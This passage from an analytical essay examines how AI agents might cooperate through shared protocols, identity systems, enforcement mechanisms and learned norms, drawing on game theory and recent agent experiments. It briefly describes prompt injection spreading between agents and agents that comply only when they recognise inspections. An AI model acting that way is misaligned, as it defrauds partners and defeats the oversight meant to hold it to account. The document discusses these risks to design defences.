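Developers have since replaced the models in all these studies with stronger ones. Two of the fifteen in GT-HarmBench, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, became unavailable before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their measurements. The broad pattern of defection in single rounds and cooperation under clear mechanisms may well carry over to newer models, because it has a theoretical explanation. Rankings of particular models and exact scores for mechanisms probably will not. Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for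 each piece of cooperation infrastructure, listing its requirements, its theoretical guarantees, the implementation tested and what went wrong. The card would also need a date and a list of the models tested, and someone would have to rerun the tests whenever a major new model joined the platform.

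## Shared standards and protocols for agents

In CoopEval, the researchers' software kept every record and carried out every contract. On an open marketplace, somebody has to build systems that do this, and competing companies have to agree to use them. Premise 4 is that developers, platforms and governments can adopt standards and norms and enforce them, even on strong agents. Adopting a technical standard is probably the easiest part, because a company usually gains by using the same standard as everyone else.

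### Choosing a standard

A *protocol* is a set of rules for the form and order of the messages that systems exchange. Suppose half the agents in a market were built for protocol A and half for protocol B. Each agent's gain is 10 multiplied by the share of agents that use its protocol, since those are the agents it can deal with. It gains 2 more if it uses the protocol it was built for, because its developer doesn't have to rewrite anything.

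| | Agents built for A | Agents built for B |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone uses A** | 12 | 10 |
| **Everyone uses B** | 10 | 12 |
| **Each uses its home protocol** | 7 | 7 |

Every agent would rather share either protocol than stay split, but the two camps disagree about which one to share. Game theorists call this the *battle of the sexes*, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities.

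The split can last even though it is the worst of the three outcomes for everyone. An agent that switches alone gets 5 instead of 7, so none does. If a is the share of agents using A, an agent built for B gains by switching only if 10a > 10(1 − a) + 2, so a must be above 60 per cent. Below that, an agent that has switched would do better to go back. A's sponsor therefore has to win over a fifth of B's agents before the rest have a reason to follow, which is why sponsors sign up large partners early.

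Once everyone uses A, nobody has to enforce it, because even an agent built for B would get 10 by staying with A and only 2 by leaving on its own. An established standard is therefore a convention that each agent follows because the others do.

The same force keeps bad standards in place. Suppose everyone uses A, and someone introduces B, a more secure protocol worth 14 times the share of agents using it. Every agent would be better off if all of them switched. But agents built for B don't gain by switching until about 42 per cent of the market has switched, and agents built for A don't gain until half has. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the real example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet providers use to tell each other which routes traffic can take. Any provider can claim a route without proving that it has one. In 2008, a Pakistani provider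 trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. Providers have been slow to adopt a version that can verify routes.

A market can also keep both standards if a gateway translates between them. Suppose the market is evenly split and translation preserves 80 per cent of the value of a deal. Each agent then gets 5 from deals within its own standard, 4 from translated deals and 2 from using the standard it was built for. The total of 11 equals the average under a single standard. But a dominant sponsor may not want a gateway. When A has 70 per cent of the market, an agent built for B gets 10.6 by staying on B with a gateway and 9.4 by switching to A. Without a gateway, it gets 5 by staying and 7 by switching, so A's sponsor can win the rest of the market by blocking translation.

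Agents can also support both protocols, and language models may make this easy. Chan and colleagues describe a scheme in which agents first negotiate in ordinary language and then agree on a more efficient data format for the rest of their exchange. If supporting both protocols reduces an agent's payoff by 1, an agent that does so when the population is evenly split gets 11 instead of 7. However, if all the agents built for A support both, those built for B get 12 without having to support A, so each group would prefer that the other support both.

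### What a common protocol leaves unsolved

A common protocol doesn't change the payoffs of the swap between the courier's agent and the studio's agent. An agent that departs from the protocol mostly hurts itself, because nobody can read its messages. But an agent that sends a valid promise and then breaks it gets 3 if its partner is honest, instead of the 2 that each gets from an honest swap. Self-interest therefore sustains communication standards but not honest dealing.

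A common protocol can create dilemmas that agents would otherwise avoid. Suppose either agent can decline to deal and keep 1, and connecting their two systems with custom software costs each of them 1.2. Even an honest swap would then leave each with only 0.8, so they don't deal. If a standard cuts the cost to 0.1, an honest swap is worth 1.9 to each. But an agent that cheats an honest partner gets 2.9 and leaves the partner with −0.1.

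Making connections easier to build still matters a great deal. If twenty companies each need custom software for every partner, they need 190 connections, but with a common protocol each company builds only one. Standards also supply information that reputation and contracts need to support cooperation. In the earlier examples, reputation worked only if partners knew an agent's record more than 62.5 per cent of the time, and contracts worked only if cheats were caught and charged more than two-thirds of the time. If a shared format for delivery receipts raised both figures from 50 to 75 per cent, both mechanisms would work without changing any agent's goals.

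### The parts of agent infrastructure

Chan and colleagues give the most complete account of what such systems might include. They compare agent infrastructure with traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without changing the drivers, and they compare training an agent with driving lessons. They divide infrastructure into three functions. *Attribution* links actions and information to particular agents or people, *interaction* shapes how agents deal with others, and *response* detects and repairs harm. The last column below extends their discussion of adoption to every part:

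| Function | Part | What it does | Who has to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Links an agent to a person or company | A platform and its users |
| Attribution | Certification | Makes, checks and revokes claims about an agent | Certifiers and those who rely on them |
| Attribution | Agent ID | Identifies one running copy of an agent | Everyone who needs to recognise it |
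| Interaction | Agent channel | Separates agents' traffic from other traffic | A service and most agents that use it |
| Interaction | Oversight layer | Lets a person or program stop an action | The agent's operator |
| Interaction | Communication protocol | Lets agents exchange messages | Both sides |
| Interaction | Commitment device | Enforces agreements | The parties and whoever enforces the deal |
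| Response | Incident reporting | Collects reports of harm | Witnesses and a body that responds |
| Response | Rollback | Cancels or reverses an action | The service where the action happened |

Chan and colleagues point out that oversight layers and rollbacks are useful even if few others adopt them, while communication protocols and agent IDs depend heavily on wide adoption. They consider communication protocols and commitment devices most important for cooperation problems, and oversight layers and rollbacks most useful against misuse and misaligned agents. So the tools that a company can usefully adopt alone are mostly not the ones that would help its agent cooperate with unfamiliar agents.

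Identity binding involves checking who a person or company is, then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when a victim needs legal redress, much as internet providers can identify a customer during a criminal investigation. Platforms also have their own reasons to require identity binding. Chan and colleagues cite a man who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts.

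An agent ID identifies a single running copy of a model rather than the model itself, because one model can run as thousands of separate copies for different users. The ID can also carry that copy's certificates. It could link an agent to the sub-agents it creates, which would prevent an owner from hiding a harmful task by splitting it up. Existing login tokens don't do this, since each works with a single service.

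Certificates can cover which tools an agent may use, how closely people supervise it, or how it handles confidential data. If agents prefer certified partners, developers have a reason to earn the certificates. But certification can also attract untrustworthy applicants. A company then called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, often without doing the checks it claimed to do. In 2009, Benjamin Edelman found that the sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A seal that anyone can get helps dishonest sites more than honest ones, because it makes them look trustworthy. Certifying agents is even harder, because nobody can yet guarantee how a language model will behave in general. A certificate is more useful when it covers something an auditor can check, such as whether a deposit exists.

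Commitment devices include escrow payments, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed to, and *smart contracts*, programs on a shared ledger that make payments automatically when their conditions are met. A smart contract could check a computer's log to see whether the studio delivered its hour, but it would need a reliable source of information about the physical world to check whether the courier's van arrived. An owner could also evade a commitment built into its agent by shutting the agent down.

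Incident reports are useful because the company that runs an agent often can't see the harm the agent does elsewhere. If the courier's agent sends malicious instructions to the studio's agent, only the studio may notice. The reporting system has to filter out false reports, which agents could write in large numbers to damage a rival. Rollbacks give owners less reason to prevent mistakes, and Chan and colleagues suggest insurance premiums or deductibles as a remedy. Rollbacks also can't reverse every action. A bank can return a payment, for example, but not an hour of computing time that the courier has already used.

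### What exists now

The two best-known protocols are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). MCP connects an agent to tools and data, such as its company's booking system, while A2A connects agents to one another. In A2A, each agent publishes an *agent card*, a structured description of what it can do and how to contact it, which other agents can read before sending it a task.

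A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and joined the Agentic AI Foundation that August. The foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, also hosts MCP. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud services. These are the project's own claims, and organisations can back a protocol without relying on it. Still, support for the same protocol from rival cloud companies is fairly good evidence that developers can agree on how agents communicate.

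Payment standards are less settled. OpenAI and Stripe have published an Agentic Commerce Protocol, and companies such as OKX and Mastercard run their own services. A payment protocol handles only part of an exchange, since it can transfer money without establishing whether the goods were satisfactory.

To identify agents, developers are mostly adapting systems designed for people and ordinary software. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account, and SPIFFE gives running programs identities that other programs can check. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) argues that systems built for long-lived human accounts suit agents badly. It proposes short-lived identities tied to verifiable claims, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, which other systems would check at every critical operation. These checks would reveal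 when an owner had changed an agent's model. But the identities would expire too soon to build a reputation on, so records of past behavior would have to be tied to the operator.

*Agent Identity Registry* (2026) addresses the problem of easily created new identities more directly. It is a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many internet standards, and has no official status as a standard. Agents tied to a physical security component would get the highest level of trust, while others could join at a lower level. Replacing a top-level identity would presumably require new hardware, which would work like an entry fee. The lower level would keep the market open to honest newcomers but would also let cheats rejoin under new identities.

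In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to bring these efforts together. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns of a fragmented ecosystem and promises to support industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. CAISI now calls itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because an executive order in September told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

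In a separate project on agent identity, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked developers basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include, and drew more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) then set out ten principles. As summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only the access it needs for as long as it needs it. The system should also record the agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles.

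Other accounts also suggest that systems for identifying agents lag behind those for communication between them. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members work on login systems, told NIST that the identity systems agents depend on are "still maturing". In August 2026, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that the government had no unified way to identify AI agents across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). Competing companies will probably need longer than a single government to develop a shared way to identify agents.

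### One request from start to finish

Suppose the courier's agent needs an hour of computing time. It searches a directory, reads the studio agent's card and checks its credentials. The two agents agree through A2A to exchange the hour for a delivery slot and a small fee. The studio's agent then uses MCP to reserve the hour in its company's booking system and sends the courier's agent the access details.

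| Step | What the protocols can provide | What the courier's agent still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | A card it can read | That the card is accurate and the directory fair |
| Checking identity | Evidence that the agent exists and has authorisation | That someone will answer for it if it cheats |
| Agreeing terms | Messages both sides can interpret | That the studio's agent will keep its promise |
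| Reserving the hour | A working connection to the booking system | That the studio's agent will use it |
| Paying the fee | A transfer of the authorised amount | That it can recover the money if the hour never comes |
| Receiving the result | A reply in the expected format | That the access works for the full hour |

The prisoner's dilemma arises at the reservation. If the studio's agent reserves nothing and replies with false access details, it has still followed every technical rule. An escrow service could withhold the fee, and the next customer could learn of the deception from a shared record, but the platform has to provide both.

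*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether its authority was valid. The paper proposes registering every agent to an identified legal person and attaching machine-readable legal terms that software checks before each act. It lists empirical validation as an open question, so the proposal is still only a design. Some courts have settled questions of responsibility using ordinary law. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, though that case was simple because everyone knew whose chatbot it was.

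### Too many standards, or too few owners

There are now many protocols for agents, some with overlapping names. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists three with the initials ACP (IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Client Protocol for coding tools, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol), along with several systems for finding and identifying agents. An analyst she interviewed described a "land grab". Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, complain that working groups propose standards in isolation.

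This is less serious than the list suggests, because many of the protocols do different jobs, and gateways can translate between some of the competing ones. Fragmented reputation is a harder problem. A gateway needs only the two agents' permission to translate a message, but it can't show an agent's record of cheating if the platform that holds the record refuses to share it. Chan and colleagues compare this to a restaurant that cannot move its Yelp profile to Google. An agent expelled from one marketplace could therefore start again with a clean record on another, even if both used A2A.

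Others worry that one standard, or a few companies, will become too dominant. Whoever runs the directory can influence which agents get business. Branscombe notes that people from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face wrote a new discovery protocol, Agentic Resource Discovery. Chan and colleagues add that a company that depends on advertising might prefer a protocol that makes advertisements hard for agents to block. Infrastructure companies already have this kind of power. Cloudflare handles over 16 per cent of global internet traffic, according to Bandara and colleagues, and in July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers unless a site permitted them. Bandara and colleagues propose instead that agents declare who they are and whom they represent, and that sites limit how many requests agents make.

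Supporters reply that neutral bodies now govern the main protocols, and A2A's announcement presents its move to the foundation as protection against control by one vendor. Neutral governance protects the specification, but it doesn't determine who runs the directories, cloud services or reputation records, where a company could still favour its own agents. The draft identity registry would let several registrars compete. Governments can also require companies to connect their systems, as the European Union's Digital Markets Act has done for some large platforms, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to agents.

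### Security and privacy

A protocol that lets any agent contact any other also lets an attacker contact every agent. The characteristic attack is *prompt injection', in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads. If the agent passes the text on, the attack can spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. Agent IDs can help attackers choose valuable targets, and a stolen ID lets them impersonate a trusted partner. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them.

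Going without dedicated protocols is not obviously safer, because agents then use websites designed for people, where attackers can hide instructions in a page. A separate channel for agents gives attackers fewer openings and lets a service block infected agents without blocking human customers. Revocable credentials and narrow permissions also limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on developers including the protections before the protocol becomes popular, since the Border Gateway Protocol shows how hard it is to add them later.

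Privacy is harder to reconcile with cooperation. Honest strangers are easiest to recognise when each agent keeps the same identity everywhere, but that identity would also let companies or criminals track the agent's user. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowing. A credential could prove only that a real person is responsible for the agent, while an intermediary holds that person's name. That would help a victim seek redress, but the agent's next partner couldn't learn from the credential alone how the agent had behaved. A platform could instead disclose a reputation score without the underlying transactions, though this would make the score harder to check. For a cheap purchase, a refundable deposit may be enough, and the agent's user could stay anonymous.

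### Whether adoption has reduced conflict

No published study seems to show that adopting MCP, A2A or an agent identity system has reduced conflict between agents. The available figures are counts of supporters and consultation responses, which measure interest in a standard rather than its effect on agents' behaviour. Yadav and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring that effect, since an explicit protocol raised the output of all eight models, but the agents lost nothing by helping.

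Chan and colleagues' main comparison is with HTTPS, the protocol that secures web pages and made online trade possible on an enormous scale. This is good evidence that a standard can support a market, but weaker evidence that a standard can make traders honest. HTTPS secures the connection to a shop even if the shop is dishonest, so shoppers also rely on legal rights to dispute fraudulent card charges.

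A marketplace could test whether shared delivery records reduce failed deals by giving a randomly chosen half of its agents access to them and comparing how often deals fail. Researchers would then need the results, but current reporting schemes would miss much of the relevant behavior. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends, on a voluntary basis, that AI developers inform affected parties, the government and the public about certain incidents. It covers agents that exceed their instructions, but would not cover an agent that cheats a partner because its owner told it to.

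## How norms arise among agents and how they are enforced

Suppose delivery robots from several companies share a loading bay, where they pass each other on the right and queue for the ramp. Passing on the right is a convention, the kind of regularity that the philosopher David Lewis analysed in 1969. A robot that passed on the left would only hinder itself, so the practice would survive even if nobody objected to breaches. Queuing is a norm, because a robot can save time by driving straight to the ramp while the others wait, and the practice would not survive unless something discouraged this.

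*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people follow a social norm only if others who matter to them follow or approve of it. A queue of robots can therefore collapse once enough of them expect the others to push in, even if every robot would rather keep the queue.

Law differs from a norm mainly in who decides the rule. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules but private individuals enforced them voluntarily. If the robots block a queue-jumper because they disapprove, they are upholding a norm. If the bay's owner publishes the queuing rule and settles disputes about it, the rule is closer to law, even if the robots do all the punishing. Deciding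 what counts as a breach and punishing it are therefore separate parts of enforcement under premise 4.

### How large a fine has to be

Like the payments in a contract, a fine deters defection only if, on average, it outweighs what the defector gains. In the three-player public goods game, an agent gains 0.5 by withholding its contribution, so a fine f that the group imposes with probability q deters it only if qf is above 0.5. If the group fines one breach in four, the fine must exceed 2, which is everything a lone free-rider has at the end of the round.

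Mistakes raise the required fine further. If an honest contributor faces a wrongful fine with probability e, contributing is better only when (q − e)f exceeds 0.5. With q at 0.25 and e at 0.05, the fine must exceed 2.5. At that level, each honest agent loses about 0.125 per round to wrongful fines, a quarter of its gain from cooperation. Doubling q to 0.5 would cut the required fine to about 1.1 and the wrongful losses to less than 0.06, so better detection helps honest agents more than harsher fines do.

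*Punish and Voice* studied people in a public goods game, then simulated agents in the same game, and found that punishment raises cooperation when it comes with a message about the norm.

### Who pays to punish

Somebody has to catch the free-rider and impose the fine. Suppose this lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.6, and the free-rider then contributes for one round, which is worth 0.5 to each of the other two agents. The contribution is worth 1 to them in total, but the punisher ends up 0.1 worse off, while the other agent gains 0.5 without punishing. Punishing is therefore a public good too, and a group that can't get its members to contribute may not get them to punish either, which is called the *second-order problem*. If the free-rider contributes for two rounds, the punisher comes out ahead, but each agent would still prefer the other to do the punishing.

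One way to sustain enforcement is to punish members who fail to punish rule-breakers. This second kind of punishment also has to be enforced, but it is needed far less often. If one deal in a hundred breaks a rule and one breach in a hundred goes unpunished, members have to punish leniency only once in 10,000 deals. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd argued in 2001 that a weak tendency to copy the majority can be enough to stabilise enforcement that disadvantages those who carry it out. Informal rules about how to punish are called *metanorms*, and they vary substantially between societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. Agents from different developers may well start with different metanorms.

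People may also have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, and a developer can build a similar motive into an agent. But developers then face the same dilemma in deciding whether to do so, as they do with training on a shared reward. A bounty avoids this problem. If the punisher keeps 1 unit of the fine, it gains 0.4 after its costs. However, it gains just as much by accusing an innocent agent, unless someone independent confirms the breach.

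The platform can also punish agents itself and charge them all for the service. If each of the three agents pays 0.2 per round, they can fund a monitor that costs 0.6 and still end with 1.3 each, compared with 1 if nobody contributes. Researchers have built systems of this kind for software agents over the past two decades. *Institutional AI* describes one pair, ISLANDER and AMELI. Designers use ISLANDER to specify rules and roles, and AMELI then mediates the agents' interactions and applies sanctions. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* notes that a controller can also stop forbidden actions outright. Blocking makes fines unnecessary, but only for acts that the platform can recognise in advance. For example, it can block a bid above an agreed limit, but it can't easily block a promise that the agent doesn't intend to keep.

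Refusing to deal with an offender is the punishment that harms the punisher least, since an agent with other partners loses almost nothing by it. But a few refusals rarely deter anyone, so most partners have to agree on who deserves to be refused.

### Conventions that nobody planned

Conventions need no punishment, and language-model agents can form them without anyone organising it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had populations of 24 agents play a *naming game*. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from the same list of ten. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see only their own last five games, and their prompts didn't mention that they belonged to a population.

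With each of the four models, the whole group settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and longer with the older Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed.

Groups settled on some letters more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents initially had no preference. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, new Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third game, they chose it about 56 per cent of the time. They nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched, but they treated the two letters differently after mismatches. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45 per cent. Such differences were enough to push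 groups towards M, so a developer who tests agents one at a time can miss a bias that appears only in groups.

Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. The 2 per cent figure was a single agent in a population of 48. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. On a platform with free identities, one owner might therefore overturn a convention alone, though a platform could use the same method to replace a bad one.

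The experiment reveals less about norms. No agent could gain by choosing a different letter from its partner, so the populations never had to deal with an agent that benefits from breaking a rule, as a queue-jumper does. Each population also consisted of copies of one model, which probably makes agreement easier, and the prompt supplied the payoffs and history an agent needs to copy a successful choice. A market with agents from several companies would be a mixed population, which Ashery and colleagues leave for later work.

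### Learning what the group punishes

To form a norm, agents have to start punishing the same things. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a *classifier*, a network that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The classifier learned which behaviour was wrong only from a public log that recorded, each time one agent could have punished another, whether it did. The agent received a bonus for punishing behaviour its classifier marked as disapproved, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else.

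In one of the two test games, agents grow red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour of the berries they last planted and tend to turn grey when they eat, which makes free-riders easy to recognise.

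On average over 20 runs, groups with the classifier filled more than half the field with one colour. They also earned more than ordinary learners, even after losses from punishment. The amount of punishment stayed about the same, so the improvement must have come from aiming it better. In the second game, a version of Cleanup, agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public log. This is encouraging for shared infrastructure, because a platform can publish a log of sanctions without knowing what anyone's agent is trying to maximise.

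The norms were less stable than they appear from the averages. The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning after an early stage of training, because otherwise earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop doing something, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops predicting that the group disapproves, so the behaviour can return.

Vinitsky and colleagues solved the second-order problem by giving agents a motive to punish. In the earlier experiment, Köster and colleagues instead awarded points for punishing. Groups of eight agents foraged among 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. Agents could fire a punishing beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent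 that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and whoever hit that agent with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Other groups had this taboo and a second one, against eating a harmless berry.

Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effect came too long after the meal. Groups with both taboos avoided it more consistently than groups with only the useful one. This is probably because agents that met more offenders early on got better at punishing them, and reliable punishment then taught everyone to comply. Some groups with a single taboo later relapsed into punishing innocent agents, which didn't happen in groups with two.

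The extra rule raised total earnings only in the middle of training, most clearly between about 20 and 40 per cent of the way through. Even a justified punishment left the group with a net loss of 20 points, and many of those punishments were for eating a harmless berry. A second useful rule might have provided the same practice, so the experiment doesn't show that a rule has to be pointless to help.

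*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) offers another reason for such "silly rules". In its formal model, groups with more of them get higher payoffs if the rules are no burden to follow, because members get more chances to see whether the group still enforces its rules. If theft is rare on a platform, a new agent may wait months to find out whether anyone punishes it. If the platform also rejects every receipt without a reference number, the agent learns on the first day that somebody checks. The rule has to be easy to follow, though, because the burden falls on everyone.

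### Newcomers who have to work out the rules

On an open platform, many agents will join a group that already has norms. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language-model agents in this position. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or similar place where everyone must follow a hidden rule, such as walking in a certain direction or queuing in an odd shape. The 50 rules are arbitrary so that models can't recall them from training. When an agent breaks the rule, everyone sees a red cross appear on it. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, and then has to complete new tasks without breaking it.

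Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 per cent of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7 per cent, so its main difficulty had been inferring the rule.

The models learned mostly from their own penalties, less from other agents' penalties, and hardly at all from seeing what went unpunished. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of another group. Other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but the model gave it up only after being penalised itself. If newcomers learn this way, most of them will break a norm before they start following it, and larger penalties won't prevent that. The best training method raised a small model's success on unfamiliar rules from zero to 13.7 per cent, but the model still learned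 almost nothing from watching others.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, used a less informative sanction. Newcomers could improve their answers to difficult exam questions by debating with two other agents, which replied "No response" unless the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Newcomers with only a memory of past debates largely failed to learn the rules, even when they ran on Claude Sonnet. They did much better with an added component that edited their messages to fit the group's norms.

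But this component also copied individual members' habits that nobody enforced. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. In nearly all versions, accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply. Children also copy pointless actions, but less often when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

Li and colleagues' results are less discouraging on this point. They gave all the established agents a habit unrelated to the rule, then retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had already mastered. It never treated the habit as the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight. It may be a stronger model than those Wynn and colleagues used, and a red cross is easier to interpret than silence. A platform can make penalties even easier to interpret by stating a reason with each one.

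### Institutions that agents can consult

Stating the rule made a large difference in *NormGym*, which supports the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield's case for institutions that AI agents can consult. She argues that norms are too numerous and change too often for developers to build them all into a model in advance. She therefore wants agents that can learn norms from sanctions, and institutions that can quickly tell them what counts as a breach.

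Her theory, developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast, holds that enforcement depends mainly on agreement about what counts as a breach. Suppose an agent gains 1 by delivering three hours late, and loses 0.15 for each of its ten partners that then refuses its next offer. If only half of them consider three hours a breach, it loses 0.75, so being late is worthwhile. If all ten accept a single ruling that it is a breach, the agent loses 1.5, more than it gained. The partners do all the punishing, but the institution's ruling makes it effective. Hadfield and Weingast argue that partners will keep following such rulings only if the rulings are clear, stable and impartial, and have other qualities associated with the rule of law.

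An institution also needs the group to recognise its authority. *Normative Modules* (2024) tested language-model agents in a community with several institutions that classified behaviour. The other agents obeyed only one of these institutions, and test agents with an added component for learning norms identified it sooner than those without the component. They were also better at ignoring an institution that nobody followed when it was the only one available. The other agents in these experiments were simple programs with fixed behaviour, so the result doesn't show how a group of language models would come to accept an institution.

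Few such institutions exist for AI agents so far. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) criticizes websites for still governing agents with a patchwork of rules written for older kinds of bot. It proposes three principles. First, users should normally be able to send an agent in their place. Second, agents should disclose whom they represent and why, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents. Third, platforms should justify any restriction by citing an actual or reasonably expected harm. Chan and colleagues likewise describe agent infrastructure as a platform for policies and norms, not a complete solution.

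Much of the research on norms for AI agents comes from one circle of researchers. Hadfield co-authored the silly-rules experiment and both studies of newcomers. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Joel Leibo and others, credits her with a critical part in most of its ideas. Wynn and colleagues cite a later version of that theory for the claim that arbitrary norms are essential to a stable social order. The experiments are still informative, but agreement among these works is weaker support than agreement among independent groups would be.

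### Bad norms, rival norms and unwatched agents

Wynn and colleagues note that group enforcement can stabilise almost any rule. Suppose a group requires each member to run a useless check that lowers its payoff by 0.3 per round. The group catches evaders a quarter of the time and fines them 2. The expected fine of 0.5 is larger than the loss from running the check, so every agent complies and is 0.3 worse off. In Vinitsky and colleagues' berry game, some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, and kept planting them. Sellers could enforce a rule against cutting prices in the same way.

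Training can also preserve norms that people have dropped. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns of this for machines that learn norms from texts such as children's stories, and language models learn from many old texts. An institution that has declared a bad rule can repeal it with one announcement, from which every agent learns that the others will stop punishing violations. An unwritten norm is harder to end, because the first agents to break it are punished until enough others join them.

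When groups have incompatible norms, they need a further rule about whose norms apply. For conventions, agents may only need to follow those of the platform where the deal takes place, much as visiting drivers follow local traffic rules. Differences over punishment are more dangerous. If one group punishes late delivery by cancelling the next order, and another regards cancellation as a breach, one late parcel can start a cycle of retaliation. Some norms directly contradict each other. One platform might require agents to disclose whom they represent, while another forbids it to protect users' privacy. An agent subject to both rules at once must break one or stop trading on one of the platforms.

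Some agents will comply only when someone is watching. In the public goods game, suppose the fine is 3 and the group inspects a quarter of the rounds. An agent that can't predict the inspections expects an average fine of 0.75 for each round in which it withholds, so it contributes. An agent that recognises every inspection contributes only in those rounds and withholds in the rest, and no fine is large enough to change this. Larger fines help if the agent sometimes guesses wrong. If the group inspects one in ten of the rounds that the agent thinks are safe, a fine of 3 costs it only 0.3 on average, which is too little to deter it, but a fine above 5 would.

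*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) makes a more fundamental objection: systems built on optimisation cannot recognise norms, so people must keep responsibility for normative judgement. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes people who follow a norm as an end in itself from those who follow it for some other benefit, such as avoiding punishment. If the objection is correct, AI agents can only do the latter. This is compatible with Hadfield and Weingast's theory, which assumes only that agents are self-interested and avoid what others punish. But it would mean that no agent would follow a norm out of conscience when violations go undetected.

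A platform has less need to catch breaches as they happen if they leave evidence. In the berry game, agents could punish another agent that had turned grey even if they had not seen it eat. A delivery receipt that neither side can alter would provide similar evidence for the swap between the courier's agent and the studio's agent.

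## Whether stronger agents have reason to take part

Fines and refusals to trade work only on an agent that would lose something by ignoring them, so an agent that can take what it wants may have no reason to join. This is the hardest objection to premise 4, that standards and norms can be enforced even on strong agents.

An agent's *outside option* is the best result it can get without joining a scheme. The *participation condition* says that an agent joins, and stays, only if membership is worth at least as much. Suppose the studio's agent can try to break into the courier's booking system and take the delivery slot. The attempt lowers its payoff by 0.5 and succeeds with probability s. The studio keeps its own computing hour, worth 1, either way, and gains the slot, worth 2, if the attempt succeeds. Its outside option is therefore worth 1 + 2s − 0.5, or 0.5 + 2s, on average. An honest swap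 gives it 2, so it does better by swapping when s is below 0.75.

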